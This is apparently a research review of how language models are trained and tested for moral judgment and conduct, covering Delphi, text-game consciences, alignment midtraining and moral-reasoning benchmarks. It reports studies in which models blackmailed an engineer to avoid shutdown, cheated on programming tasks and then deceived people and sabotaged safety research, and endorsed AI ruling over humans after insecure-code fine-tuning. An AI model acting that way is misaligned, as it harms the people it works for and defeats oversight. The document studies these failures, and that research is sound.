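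A model can score well on such a test and still do no better than chance on unusual situations. Suppose, using invented proportions, that 95% of the test examples resemble the training data, and that a model gets 95% of these right but only half of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5, or about 92.8%, the same as Delphi's. Delphi's score therefore does not rule out very poor judgment on unfamiliar situations.

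Jiang and colleagues also tested Delphi on 259 situations they wrote by adding context to simple acts, and it beat GPT-3 by 16.1%. When the added context made people's judgments more or less favorable, Delphi's verdict always moved in the same direction, and it moved by the right amount in 74.5% of cases. This is the best evidence that Delphi learned something about how circumstances change a judgment. But most of the published examples are about familiar acts, such as mowing the lawn or ignoring a phone call.

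After training on 100 more examples, Delphi also outperformed its base models at detecting hate speech and on the parts of ETHICS named after moral theories. The hate-speech result is weaker evidence of generalization than it seems, because the Norm Bank it was trained on already included thousands of social media posts labeled for offensiveness.

Talat and colleagues doubt that anyone could say what a representative sample of moral situations would look like. Researchers can still test whether the model needs labels on a particular topic, such as lending money to friends. They could remove every example about that topic from the Norm Bank, retrain the model, and measure how much its accuracy on the topic falls. A small drop would show that the model can do without those labels, but not that it had worked out the relevant norms from judgments on other topics. It could have learned them from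 T5's pretraining text, which probably includes many complaints about friends who didn't repay loans.

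## Whether moral text changes how a model acts

Delphi only gave verdicts on situations. To find out whether moral text affects how a system acts, researchers need a system that takes actions and a record of what it does.

### Moral annotation in text games

In a text adventure game, the player reads a description, types a command such as "open door" and earns points for progress. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, added moral annotations to 25 of these games from the 1980s. Over six months, a team of students went through more than 400,000 lines of source code and marked every place where a player's act had moral significance. They recorded whether the act was good or bad, whether it affected the player or others, and how serious it was, from 1 to 3. Murder is rated 3, theft 2 and attempted theft 1. An agent's immorality score is the sum of the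 ratings for its bad acts toward others in one episode.

In the agent they tested, a small language model proposes commands and another network estimates how valuable each command is for earning points. The researchers added a "conscience", a language model fine-tuned on the commonsense part of ETHICS, which scores each command for immorality. If that score is above a threshold, the agent subtracts 10 from the command's value:

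adjusted value = estimated value − 10 × (1 if the command scores as immoral, otherwise 0)

Suppose killing a lizard has an estimated value of 4 and walking north has a value of 1. The penalty lowers killing to −6, so the agent walks north. These were the average results:

| Player | Immorality | Share of available points |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without a conscience | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Agent with the ETHICS conscience | 1.90 | 3.64% |
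| Agent with the students' annotations as its conscience | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Human expert | 14.12 | 100% |

The ETHICS conscience reduced immorality by 39% and lowered the agent's score by only about 1%. Immorality fell in 22 of the 25 games, although two games account for about half of the total reduction. The small drop in score is not very impressive, because the agent earned under 4% of the available points and had few to lose. In the experts' solutions, 17.2% of the acts that earned points were immoral, so an agent good enough to finish the games might have to forgo many more points to avoid immoral acts.

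The conscience was also limited by its input, which was only the command with "I" in front, such as "I take the lantern", with no information about who owned the lantern. The students' annotations reflected the situation, which probably explains part of their advantage. The annotations are also open to dispute. In *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (2022), crowdworkers reviewed 210 of the annotated situations and considered 81% morally significant.

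In 2023, Pan and colleagues released MACHIAVELLI, a similar test built from 134 choose-your-own-adventure games. Language models labeled the games for deception, power-seeking and harm to others. Pan and colleagues found some conflict between earning points and behaving well, which they could reduce with moral instructions or a conscience like the one described above.

A conscience of this kind filters the actions of an agent that is still trained to earn points. Developers now mostly train the acting model itself on moral text.

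### Ratings, principles and stories

Human preference ratings are the most established form of moral training data, but they usually don't record why someone preferred an answer. Developers train a preference model to predict these ratings, then use its scores to train the assistant. The ratings are most reliable as a guide to situations like the ones people rated.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all of Anthropic's training against harmful behavior for its Claude 4 models consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. This training worked for chat, but when researchers gave the models tools and a job in a fictional company, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's preference model was also a poor guide in such cases. Choosing training examples by its scores worked worse than simply choosing examples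 in which the assistant behaved properly.

Written principles can supply the reasons that ratings leave out. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail the values and behavior that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and the company uses it in training. Developers can have a model rewrite draft answers to fit the principles, then train on the improved versions. They can also train a model on documents that discuss the principles, or on stories about an AI that follows them. An advantage of stories is that the narrator can explain why the AI decided as it did.

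### Documents about how AI behaves

Web text contains a great deal about AI, including science fiction about machines that turn on people. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such text affects a model's behavior. It compared four models with 6.9 billion weights, each pretrained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary text, and another on text from which software had removed most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. In one model's documents the AI systems behaved badly, and in the other's they behaved well.

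The test questions described a situation and offered two actions. One was misaligned, meaning that it went against what the AI's developers and users would want, for example by deceiving them. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any fine-tuning:

| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
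| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The right-hand column is better evidence. For each question on the left, the researchers had generated about 2,800 documents describing AIs that faced a similar choice and took the good option, so a model could do well by repeating what was in those documents. Repetition can't explain the right-hand column's drop from 40% to 6%. However, a single language model wrote all the questions, and the good options may share a style that makes them easy to identify.

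The advantage shrank but survived fine-tuning and preference training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained with bad examples also ended up better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for later training to target. If so, some of the benefit comes from learning to tell good conduct from bad, whichever kind the documents describe.

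OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the same hypothesis. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which developers add selected documents. In most settings, documents about bad AI helped about as much as documents about good AI. The effects tended to disappear after the models were trained further to reason, and the models showed no clear improvement on more realistic tests. These tests matter here because choosing between two written options is still much closer to giving a verdict than to doing a job.

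### Emergent misalignment

A developer can also change a model's conduct broadly by accident. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes without telling the user. When they asked the model about unrelated topics, it sometimes gave dangerous advice or said that AI should rule over humans. On a selected set of questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment.

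Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user in each example had requested it for a computer security class. The second result is especially informative because only the apparent motive differed.

None of the examples contained anything about AI ruling over humans, so the model must already have associated that idea with secretly writing bad code. One explanation is that both fit the same type of character. In novels and news reports, a person who knowingly sells faulty brakes is also likely to lie about other things. If a model has learned from such text which traits go together, training it to sabotage code may raise the probability of everything else a saboteur would say.

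Some direct evidence supports this. OpenAI researchers found that features in GPT-4o associated with morally dubious characters became more active after the bad fine-tuning. Altering the strongest of these features changed how often the model gave misaligned answers. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in a test scenario had a name other than Claude. They think the model then draws less on the character that Anthropic trained and more on how AIs behave in fiction.

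The model may instead have learned a general preference for harmful answers without taking on a character. Reblitz-Richardson's finding that the directions for different moral foundations partly overlap fits either explanation, but the two explanations predict different behavior. A model that had taken on the character of a con man should lie a lot but seldom threaten anyone, while a model with a general preference for harm should both lie and threaten people.

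Another possibility is that the fine-tuning weakened the company's earlier safety training and exposed behavior learned in pretraining. The secure-code comparison shows that fine-tuning on code doesn't always do this, though insecure code could do more damage to the safety training. The OpenAI researchers also found that a few hundred good examples restored good behavior. This suggests that the bad examples had mostly changed which behavior the model produced, without destroying what it had learned about behaving well.

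Later in 2025, Anthropic researchers reported a related effect in the company's own models. After learning to cheat on programming tasks, the models also deceived people and sabotaged safety research in tests. Safety training in chat improved their behavior in chat much more than in tasks where they acted as agents. When the researchers told the models during training that cheating was acceptable, the bad behavior mostly did not spread. As with the security class, the spread seems to depend on what the act implied about whoever did it.

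Good behavior may spread in a similar way. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* that OpenAI rewarded models for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training didn't cover. OpenAI is reporting on its own method, but the result fits the evidence that moral traits are linked.

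### Demonstrations and explanations

If traits are linked, training on a few examples might produce good conduct in many situations, provided the examples convey the right reasons. Kutasov and colleagues compared examples with and without such reasons. Their tests, again on Anthropic's own models, gave Claude Sonnet 4 a goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

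| Additional training | Misaligned acts |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an assistant refusing similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the assistant also discusses its values | About 3% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | About 3% or lower |

The assistant behaved well in all the examples of temptation, so its actions alone can't explain the difference between 15% and 3%. Repeating some of the comparisons with equal numbers of examples gave similar results.

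The advice examples are even better evidence of generalization. In them, a user faced the dilemma and the assistant only gave advice, yet the model's own conduct improved after training on them, when it had tools and had to act. The advice data came to 3 million tokens, compared with about 85 million for the largest set of temptation examples. The advice-trained model also did better on a broader assessment of its behavior.

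Giving advice was not enough on its own. In the last step of preparing the data, a model rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, the rate of misaligned acts was 19%, only slightly better than with no additional training.

These results favor explanation over bare demonstration, but they don't isolate its effect. To get answers that discussed values, the researchers had temporarily instructed the model to be open, respect rules and leave final decisions to humans. The answers may therefore have taught stricter obedience as well as better reasons. A useful test would keep the actions and the length of the explanations the same, and vary only whether the explanations give good reasons.

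Anthropic trained models on documents about its constitution, together with stories about AIs that behave well. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In separate runs, the benefit of constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Outside Anthropic, the evidence for documents is mixed. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tried to make a small Llama model more compassionate toward animals. A version trained on documents scored 77% on their test, and one trained on questions and answers scored 40%. But the documents provided 5.12 million tokens of relevant training, about 27 times the 0.19 million from the answers. The gap fell to about six points after 2,500 examples of ordinary fine-tuning and almost vanished after 5,000. The test graded written answers, so it couldn't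 show whether either version would treat animals better.

McDougall, Conmy and Nanda (2026), in *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, found that training on chats gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash lasting traits, which also appeared in unfamiliar situations. Chats, like documents, can therefore have broad effects when used for training, and the explanation in a chat example may matter more than its format.

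*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) gives the most reason for skepticism. The researchers invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk can follow a charter, which shares out the work among qualified crews, or hire whichever crew is cheapest. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the cheapest crew was also the right choice under the charter.

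When the two later favored different crews, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The examples had left open which of the two to follow, and the documents had settled it. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning after replacing 164 of the examples, 2% of the set, with ones in which the clerk broke the charter to save money. This time the model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

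The 2% figure understates the documents' influence, since the other 98% of the examples had no bearing on which motive should take priority. Even so, 164 short examples outweighed a huge number of documents. The charter is also a set of invented work rules, and a norm such as honesty, which appears throughout ordinary text, might be harder to train away.

Another experiment tested whether describing a rule can replace demonstrating it. The fine-tuning examples required only five of the charter's seven clauses. Training on charter documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, and from 26% to 37% in a smaller Gemma model. The gains were smaller when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of those two clauses with general descriptions.

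These results are compatible with Anthropic's, because Anthropic's later training supported the constitution, while Baines and colleagues deliberately added examples that went against the charter. But a commercial model goes through so much training that its developers can hardly be sure none of it rewards the wrong motive. Baines and colleagues ran most of their conditions only once and acknowledge that companies may have better methods.

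### When judgment and action come apart

Asking a model about its values is a poor way to predict how it will act. In the charter experiment, a model that followed the charter 90% of the time and one that followed it 13% of the time described and endorsed it about equally. In a version with a different model and reinforcement learning, the model often discussed the charter in its written reasoning, sometimes quoting it, and then chose the cheaper crew anyway.

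In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar consider language models' moral understanding to be far ahead of their moral behavior. Some studies have compared the two directly. *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* tests models for moral dumbfounding, in which people condemn a harmless taboo act but struggle to say what is wrong with it. GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5 judged such acts much as people do, though slightly more leniently. The models' wrongness ratings depended on how much an act would bother someone, not on how much harm they attributed to it. Text alone was apparently enough to reproduce this pattern in human judgment.

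The researchers then asked GPT-5, working as an agent, to help with the acts. It consistently condemned the acts but often helped anyway. It always refused in a comparison case where the user stated a malicious purpose.

The study presents this as a failure to turn moral judgment into action, but a more charitable interpretation is possible. A librarian may lend an adult a book she finds disgusting, believing that other people's harmless choices are their own business. GPT-5's behavior fits that principle, since it refused when someone meant harm. It also fits training to refuse dangerous requests and comply with the rest. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by asking the model for help with acts that are wrong but neither dangerous nor openly malicious, such as breaking a promise to a friend.

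How a model acts can also depend on how a choice is presented. In *TPvG*, Zhang, Yu and Liu (2026) gave 11 models a written version of an experiment in which people could keep money or spend it to weaken electric shocks to someone else. Most of the models were older ones, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. They kept an average of £0.36 when they had to say once what they would do, but £7.28 when they decided how much to spend in each of a series of trials. Nine of the models became more selfish, while two Qwen models never kept anything.

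The wording may explain part of this difference. The single question, "What would you choose to do?", invites a statement of principle, while the repeated question was about how much to spend, which made a compromise easier. But an agent at work is more likely to face the repeated kind of question, and nearly all of these models would have looked generous if tested only on the single one.

In another version, the prompt described how the other person's hand moved after each shock, and the average amount the models kept fell to £4.86. People in the original experiment, by contrast, kept more money as the situation became more real. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models respond to words about harm in the prompt. The comparison is loose because the models had no money to lose and nobody received a shock.

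## Tests of moral reasoning

In most tests of moral reasoning, a model has nothing to do except answer. It receives a written scenario and returns a verdict, sometimes with reasons. Snoswell and colleagues searched for papers since 2020 that tested the moral competence of language models, and by July 2025 they had found 69. They sorted the papers partly by the material that the models had to judge:

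| Material | Papers |
|---|---|
| Artificial dilemmas, such as runaway trolleys | 37 |
| Staged everyday scenarios | 24 |
| Cases found in real life | 14 |
| Anything other than text | 5 |
| A raw stream of information | 1 |

A paper can count in more than one row. The raw stream comes from the annotated text adventure games, where a player comes across the morally important facts among descriptions of rooms and objects. In almost all the other papers, whoever wrote or chose the scenario had already picked out those facts. Snoswell and colleagues call this moral packaging.

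All but one of the papers had models give verdicts, and 52 compared those verdicts with a reference standard such as crowdworkers' labels. Fewer than half (33) had the model justify its verdict. Only three tested whether a model could recognize that it needed more information. If someone asks "Should I report my coworker?", a sensible adviser would first ask what the coworker did, but most tests give credit only for a verdict.

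Critics of Delphi pointed out that a model that matches people's verdicts also reproduces their mistakes. Kilov and colleagues compare such a model to a program that predicts people's answers to mathematical questions, including errors such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller. They cite a 2022 paper by Albrecht, Kitanidis and Fetterman, who found that language models with "superhuman" scores on ethics datasets still made moral mistakes that people rarely make. Albrecht and colleagues could also reverse the models' verdicts by rewording a scenario without changing its moral content.

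Researchers disagree about what to measure instead. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* observes that benchmarks define moral competence differently, which leads to different conclusions about what models can do.

### The *Nature* roadmap

In a 2026 roadmap in *Nature*, Haas, May and colleagues explain how a test could detect competence as well as performance. They think competence is probably the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale. UAB Reporter describes three challenges in the roadmap.

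A model may give the right answer on a test of moral reasoning by imitating published commentary on the standard dilemmas, or by guessing what answer people want. Haas and colleagues therefore propose adversarial questions that no model has seen before, such as one about artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. This sounds like incest, so a model that relied on familiar associations might condemn the arrangement for that reason alone. Once researchers publish such a question, however, the next model may train on it.

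Another challenge, which the roadmap calls moral multidimensionality, is that a verdict can depend on many features of the context. The proposed test uses scenarios with interchangeable parts, some morally relevant (the surprise party in Anna's case) and some not (the day of the week). One simple way to score the results would be:

discrimination = share of relevant changes that alter the verdict − share of irrelevant changes that alter it

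A model that always gives the same verdict scores 0, and so does one that answers at random, because its verdict changes equally often after relevant and irrelevant changes. A model that changes its verdict after 90% of the relevant changes and 20% of the irrelevant ones scores 0.7. Someone has to decide which changes are irrelevant, and this is difficult. The day of the week doesn't affect the verdict on Anna's lie, but it matters if a manager asks an observant Jewish employee to work on a Saturday.

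The last challenge is pluralism, because norms differ between cultures and between areas of life. Haas and colleagues don't think a clever test can solve this. They suggest that developing tests for particular cultures may require a joint global effort.

The roadmap also recommends that testers repeat each scenario in different words and formats. In one study it cites, models gave substantially different, sometimes opposite, answers to the same questions depending on whether they had to choose from a list or write a brief answer.

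### Changes that should not matter

The best-documented case of this fragility involves the driverless-car dilemmas from the Moral Machine. Takemoto adapted them for language models and reported that most of the models, like people, preferred to save more lives and to save humans over pets. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated the experiment with a small Llama 2 model and got almost the same results. When they changed the labels of the two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", nearly all of the model's apparent preferences reversed.

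With the new labels, the model almost always chose "(B)" or refused to choose. This habit could look like a moral preference because Takemoto's software had not distributed each kind of outcome equally between the labels. When the two groups differed in size, choosing "Case 1" saved the larger group in 6,256 of 8,342 scenarios, or 75%. A model that always answered "Case 1" would seem to prefer saving more people, and one that always chose the second option would seem to prefer saving fewer.

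Oh and Demberg balanced the scenarios and tested four models with 16 versions of the prompt. Some versions swapped the labels or the order of the options, and others changed only punctuation or a few words.

| Model | Answers changed, "Case" labels | Answers changed, letter labels | Same answer in all 16 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 48% | 58% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 20% | 41% | 0.01% |
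| Llama 3 8B | 34% | 42% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16% | 25% | 12.6% |

The last column is a strict measure, because a single change in 15 rewordings makes a scenario count as inconsistent. If each rewording independently changed 13% of a model's answers, only 0.87¹⁵, or about 12%, of the scenarios would keep the same answer throughout. The average rates of change are a fairer measure, but they are still too high for anyone to trust such a system with these choices.

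Some inconsistency may be harmless. Oh and Demberg also used pairs of outcomes that differed in only one respect, and counted an answer as changed if it differed under either set of labels. The largest model's answer changed in 70% of the pairs that differed only in gender, 22% of those that differed in the number of lives, and 16% of those with humans against pets. Someone who thinks that gender should make no difference has no reason to choose consistently between a man and a woman, but changing the answer about how many people to save is much harder to excuse.

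The models were highly accurate when one option killed people and the other spared them, so they could follow the instructions. Oh and Demberg conclude that the models cannot reason morally about dilemmas. This is fair for the smaller models but too strong for the largest one, which was fairly steady on questions where most people have firm views. The models all date from 2023 and 2024, but the study remains useful, mainly for its warning that an unbalanced set of test options can make a model's response habit look like a moral value.

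*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) added irrelevant emotional material to moral scenarios. According to a summary in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, such material can shift models' judgments by more than 30%, even when the scenario has little ambiguity.

The results vary more than that figure suggests. In a 3-billion-weight Llama model, distractors of every emotional tone made the moral action less probable, and negative ones tended to have the largest effect. In a 4-billion-weight Qwen model, the effect depended on what was at stake. In ambiguous scenarios, distractors made actions linked to loyalty less probable and those linked to pleasure or freedom more probable. Distractors had no statistically significant effect on how strongly the models' reasoning about Reddit dilemmas drew on each moral foundation, though a model could cite the same foundations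 and still reach a different verdict.

Irrelevant influences can sway people too, so a fair comparison would give people and language models the same distractors. Cheung, Maier and Lieder made this kind of comparison in 2025 and reported that the models showed stronger cognitive biases than people in moral decisions.

### Hiding the relevant facts among others

Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments to find out whether scenarios that highlight the moral issues make models look better at moral reasoning than they are. They tested GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3. For each scenario, a model had to list the morally relevant facts, divide 100 points among them by importance and explain why each mattered. It then had to reach an overall judgment and name any further information that might be relevant.

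The first experiment used 12 vignettes from published research, including Moral Stories. The researchers collected answers from 22 laypeople and selected the best human answer to each vignette. Then 590 other people compared pairs of answers and chose the better one on each of the five tasks.

A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns these choices into a score for each system. If two systems have scores *a* and *b*, then:

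probability that the first wins = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*))

The lay answers have a score of 0. GPT-4o scored 0.33 for identifying the relevant facts, so its answers should be preferred in about 58% of comparisons with the lay answers on that task.

The second experiment used 12 new scenarios based on an unpublished collection of realistic narratives. GPT-4o rewrote them to remove morally loaded language, and the relevant facts were now among irrelevant details. Professional philosophers answered as well as laypeople, and 586 people made the comparisons. Here are the win rates against laypeople for identifying the relevant facts, calculated from the published scores:

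| Model | Published vignettes | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |

In the first experiment, no model did significantly worse than the laypeople on any task. In the second, three models did worse at identifying the relevant facts, and two of them, Claude and Gemini, also did worse at judging how important the facts were. None differed clearly from the laypeople in explaining why the facts mattered or in reaching a conclusion. We would expect this pattern from models that pick out the wrong facts but reason adequately about them.

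The drop could have other causes. Each score depends on a comparison with 12 hand-picked human answers, so a better batch in the second experiment would have lowered every model's score. The models also lost most of their advantages on the other tasks, which a better batch could explain. The people who made the comparisons also changed, from mostly North Americans to mostly Britons. A cleaner experiment would use the same scenarios with and without the irrelevant details.

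The first result is more impressive because the models were compared with hand-picked lay answers, which were better than average. For the same reason, a model that did slightly worse than the chosen answers in the second experiment might still have done better than a typical person.

The philosophers did no better than the laypeople on any task. Perhaps training in philosophy doesn't help much with everyday problems between people, the subject of all the scenarios. Or perhaps the people making the comparisons couldn't recognize better reasoning, in which case their opinions of the models are also less reliable. The models are now old, and the experiments can't show whether newer ones have the same weakness. Still, the experiments give good reason to doubt any claim about moral sensitivity that rests on packaged scenarios.

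### MoReBench

In *MoReBench* (2025), Chiu, Lee and colleagues graded models on their reasoning instead of their verdicts. They recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, most with doctorates, to write rubrics for 1,000 scenarios. In some, a person wants advice, such as whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend made to show they care. In others, an AI has to decide for itself, for example whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

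The rubrics contain 23,018 criteria, at least 20 for each scenario. Criteria for points that a good answer should include have weights from 1 to 3, and criteria for faults have weights from −1 to −3. An answer earns a criterion's weight, ignoring the sign, by including the good point or avoiding the fault, and its score is the share of the total weight that it earns. Suppose a short rubric has good points weighted 3, 2 and 2, and one fault weighted −3. An answer that includes the first two points and avoids the fault earns 3 + 2 + 3 out of 10, or 80%. An answer that includes none of the good points but avoids the fault still earns 30%.

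Chiu and colleagues applied the rubrics mainly to thinking traces, the notes that many recent models write before they answer. Another language model decided whether the notes met each criterion. On average, the 14 models met 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, 53% of those about identifying relevant considerations, and 48% of those about weighing considerations against one another. Scores barely correlated with benchmarks for math, code or general knowledge, and the largest model in a family often did worse than a smaller one.

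Chiu and colleagues conclude that recent gains in technical reasoning have not fully carried over to moral reasoning. But it is odd to grade notes this way. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1's notes contained little more than a plan to give a balanced analysis with practical solutions, which is a sensible note but would be a poor answer. This habit may explain why the model met only 32% of the criteria for helpfulness. The researchers also often had only a summary of the notes from commercial models. Longer notes meet more criteria, which probably explains some of the smaller models' success. When the researchers corrected for length, the largest model came first in most of the families.

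The experts' own answers are the most useful comparison. For 30 of the scenarios, experts wrote model answers of about 500 words, and other experts wrote equally careful answers that reached the opposite conclusion. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55, so the rubrics don't seem to favor one conclusion. But both scores are surprisingly low for answers that experts wrote to be good, and their scale is unclear. The published formula runs from −1 to 1, so 0.53 would mean that an answer earned about 77% of the weight, while the accompanying description implies that it would mean 53%. On either reading, a model that earns 70% is not obviously worse than a philosopher.

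A separate set of 150 scenarios tested whether models could reason within a particular moral theory. They did best with Kant's ethics (66%) and utilitarianism (65%), and less well with virtue ethics (58%) and contractarianism (57%), which bases morality on agreements that self-interested people would make. Chiu and colleagues suggest that models may do better with the first two theories because they are more common in academic writing.

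### A reply to MoReBench

Menghang Zhu and Seth Lazar wrote *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* as a reply to MoReBench. Lazar already knew the case against the models from working on the survey of 69 papers and both of Kilov's experiments. Zhu and Lazar argue that the comparison between experts and models was unfair because they had different tasks. The experts listed everything a good answer might mention, whereas each model had to write one answer, and a sensible answer doesn't mention everything.

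They therefore asked models to write rubrics for 100 of the scenarios. The language model that had graded the original answers then checked how many of the experts' points each rubric included, taking account of the points' weights. The table compares these results with the same models' scores for ordinary answers.

| Model | Experts' points in the model's rubric | Score for an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
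| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

Zhu and Lazar conclude that the models, even small ones, can identify nearly all of the considerations that philosophers do. But the scores may be high because the measure is too lenient, since it barely distinguishes between models of very different ability. In the lower half of the table, a model with 3 billion weights comes within eight points of the best one, and Mistral 7B does better than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

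A rubric can earn credit with very general points such as "Considers the interests of everyone affected," which fits almost any dilemma. A generous grader might accept it as covering an expert's point about a particular patient or coworker. The measure also doesn't penalize a model for listing irrelevant considerations. Researchers could check for leniency by comparing the experts' points with a rubric the model wrote for a different scenario. If that rubric still captured 70% of the points, most of the 89% would be due to generic content, whereas a result of 20% would make Zhu and Lazar's interpretation look much stronger.

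They also counted the considerations that only one side had included, using the 100 scenarios in which the experts seemed to have the most points of their own. Even there, the models' rubrics had 5,748 unique points and the experts' had 2,542, a ratio of about 2.3 to 1. But 2,559 of the models' points were about practical wisdom or framing, such as presenting the dilemma in a balanced way, and 829 were about uncertainty and the limits of one's perspective. Many of these describe how to write a good analysis instead of naming a fact that matters morally. Without those two categories, the ratio falls to about 1.4 to 1.

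Of the points that only one side made, the models made far more about deception (185 against 23) and dignity (50 against 4). The experts made more about general duties and rights (101 against 31) and about effects on people's careers, finances or reputations (152 against 85).

Zhu and Lazar also criticize the wording of the experts' criteria. The instructions said that each criterion should cover one thing and apply to most good answers, but many criteria didn't. Some combined two requirements, such as a solution that is both suitable and humane, so an answer that met only one got no credit. GPT-5.4 identified 44% of the criteria as too specific and proposed more general versions, which another model reviewed. With the new wording, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

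Easier criteria would raise scores regardless of how well the models reasoned, so the increase doesn't show that the original scores were wrong. The revised test also barely separates the models. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88.9%. GPT-5.4's score rose by 19.6 points, close to the average of 18.4, so its rewriting doesn't seem to have favored its own answers much.

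The reply succeeds as a criticism of MoReBench. Modest scores on those rubrics are poor evidence that models reason badly, especially since the experts' own answers also fell well short of full marks. The reply gives less support to the claim that models reason well. It shows that even small models can list the kinds of consideration philosophers look for in a dilemma, which is roughly what we would expect from a program trained on an enormous amount of human discussion.

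Listing considerations is also easier than deciding which should prevail. Someone can write down both "your friend's feelings" and "your own health" without knowing what to do about the unappealing meal. Zhu and Lazar accept that rubrics cannot test whether a recommendation follows logically from the considerations behind it. They also limit their claim to structured dilemmas, and say that a model could write excellent rubrics and still fail in a messier situation where it had to work out for itself what matters. Their results are therefore compatible with those of Kilov's second experiment.

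### Reasoning or rhetoric

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, people rated a language model's moral evaluations as better than those written by humans, although they could tell which were which. The researchers suggest that the task may have been too simple, and that a harder test would compare the model with people trained in ethics. A deeper problem with such ratings is that well-written reasons may have little to do with how the model reached its verdict.

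Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, looked for signs of such a gap. They gave 13 language models six classic dilemmas, including the Heinz dilemma, in which a man whose wife is dying considers stealing a drug he cannot afford. They then used other language models to assign each of the more than 600 answers to one of Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. People in the lowest two stages cite punishment and self-interest, those in the middle two cite other people's expectations and society's rules, and those in the highest two cite abstract principles such as justice and human rights.

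| Stages | Models' answers | Typical for people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1% | About 15% |
| 3 and 4 | 13% | About 65% |
| 5 and 6 | 86% | About 20% |

Even the smallest model, with 8 billion weights, averaged stage 5.17. The average stage varied little across dilemmas, from 5.28 to 5.61. Kasat and colleagues call this moral ventriloquism. They hypothesize that fine-tuning teaches models to use the language of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning that normally goes with it.

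The high stages alone are weak evidence for this. Much of the writing about the Heinz dilemma is by philosophers and psychologists, so one would expect a model's answers to differ from an average person's. A model can also reason at the same stage in every dilemma without ignoring the differences between them, contrary to what Kasat and colleagues claim. A judge who appeals to principles in every case can still decide the cases differently.

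They also acknowledge a possible circularity. Companies train assistants to give answers that respect rights and avoid harm, and much the same vocabulary counts toward Kohlberg's highest stages. The models that assigned the stages had similar training, and no human annotators checked the results.

Comparing the models' reasons with their choices provides more relevant evidence. In most models the two broadly matched. In some, most noticeably GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, the reasons were typical of stages 5 and 6 while the choices seemed more typical of stages 3 and 4. The mismatch was smallest in DeepSeek R1 and the largest Qwen model, which both had extra training in reasoning.

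A mismatch of this kind would be a serious fault, but it is hard to measure. Kohlberg assigned stages to people's reasons, and someone at any stage might decide that Heinz should steal the drug or that he shouldn't, so it is doubtful that a choice has a stage at all. A clearer test would be whether the stated reasons support the choice. If a model's answer includes the claim that life always matters more than property but concludes that Heinz should not steal the drug, the answer is contradictory on any theory of development.

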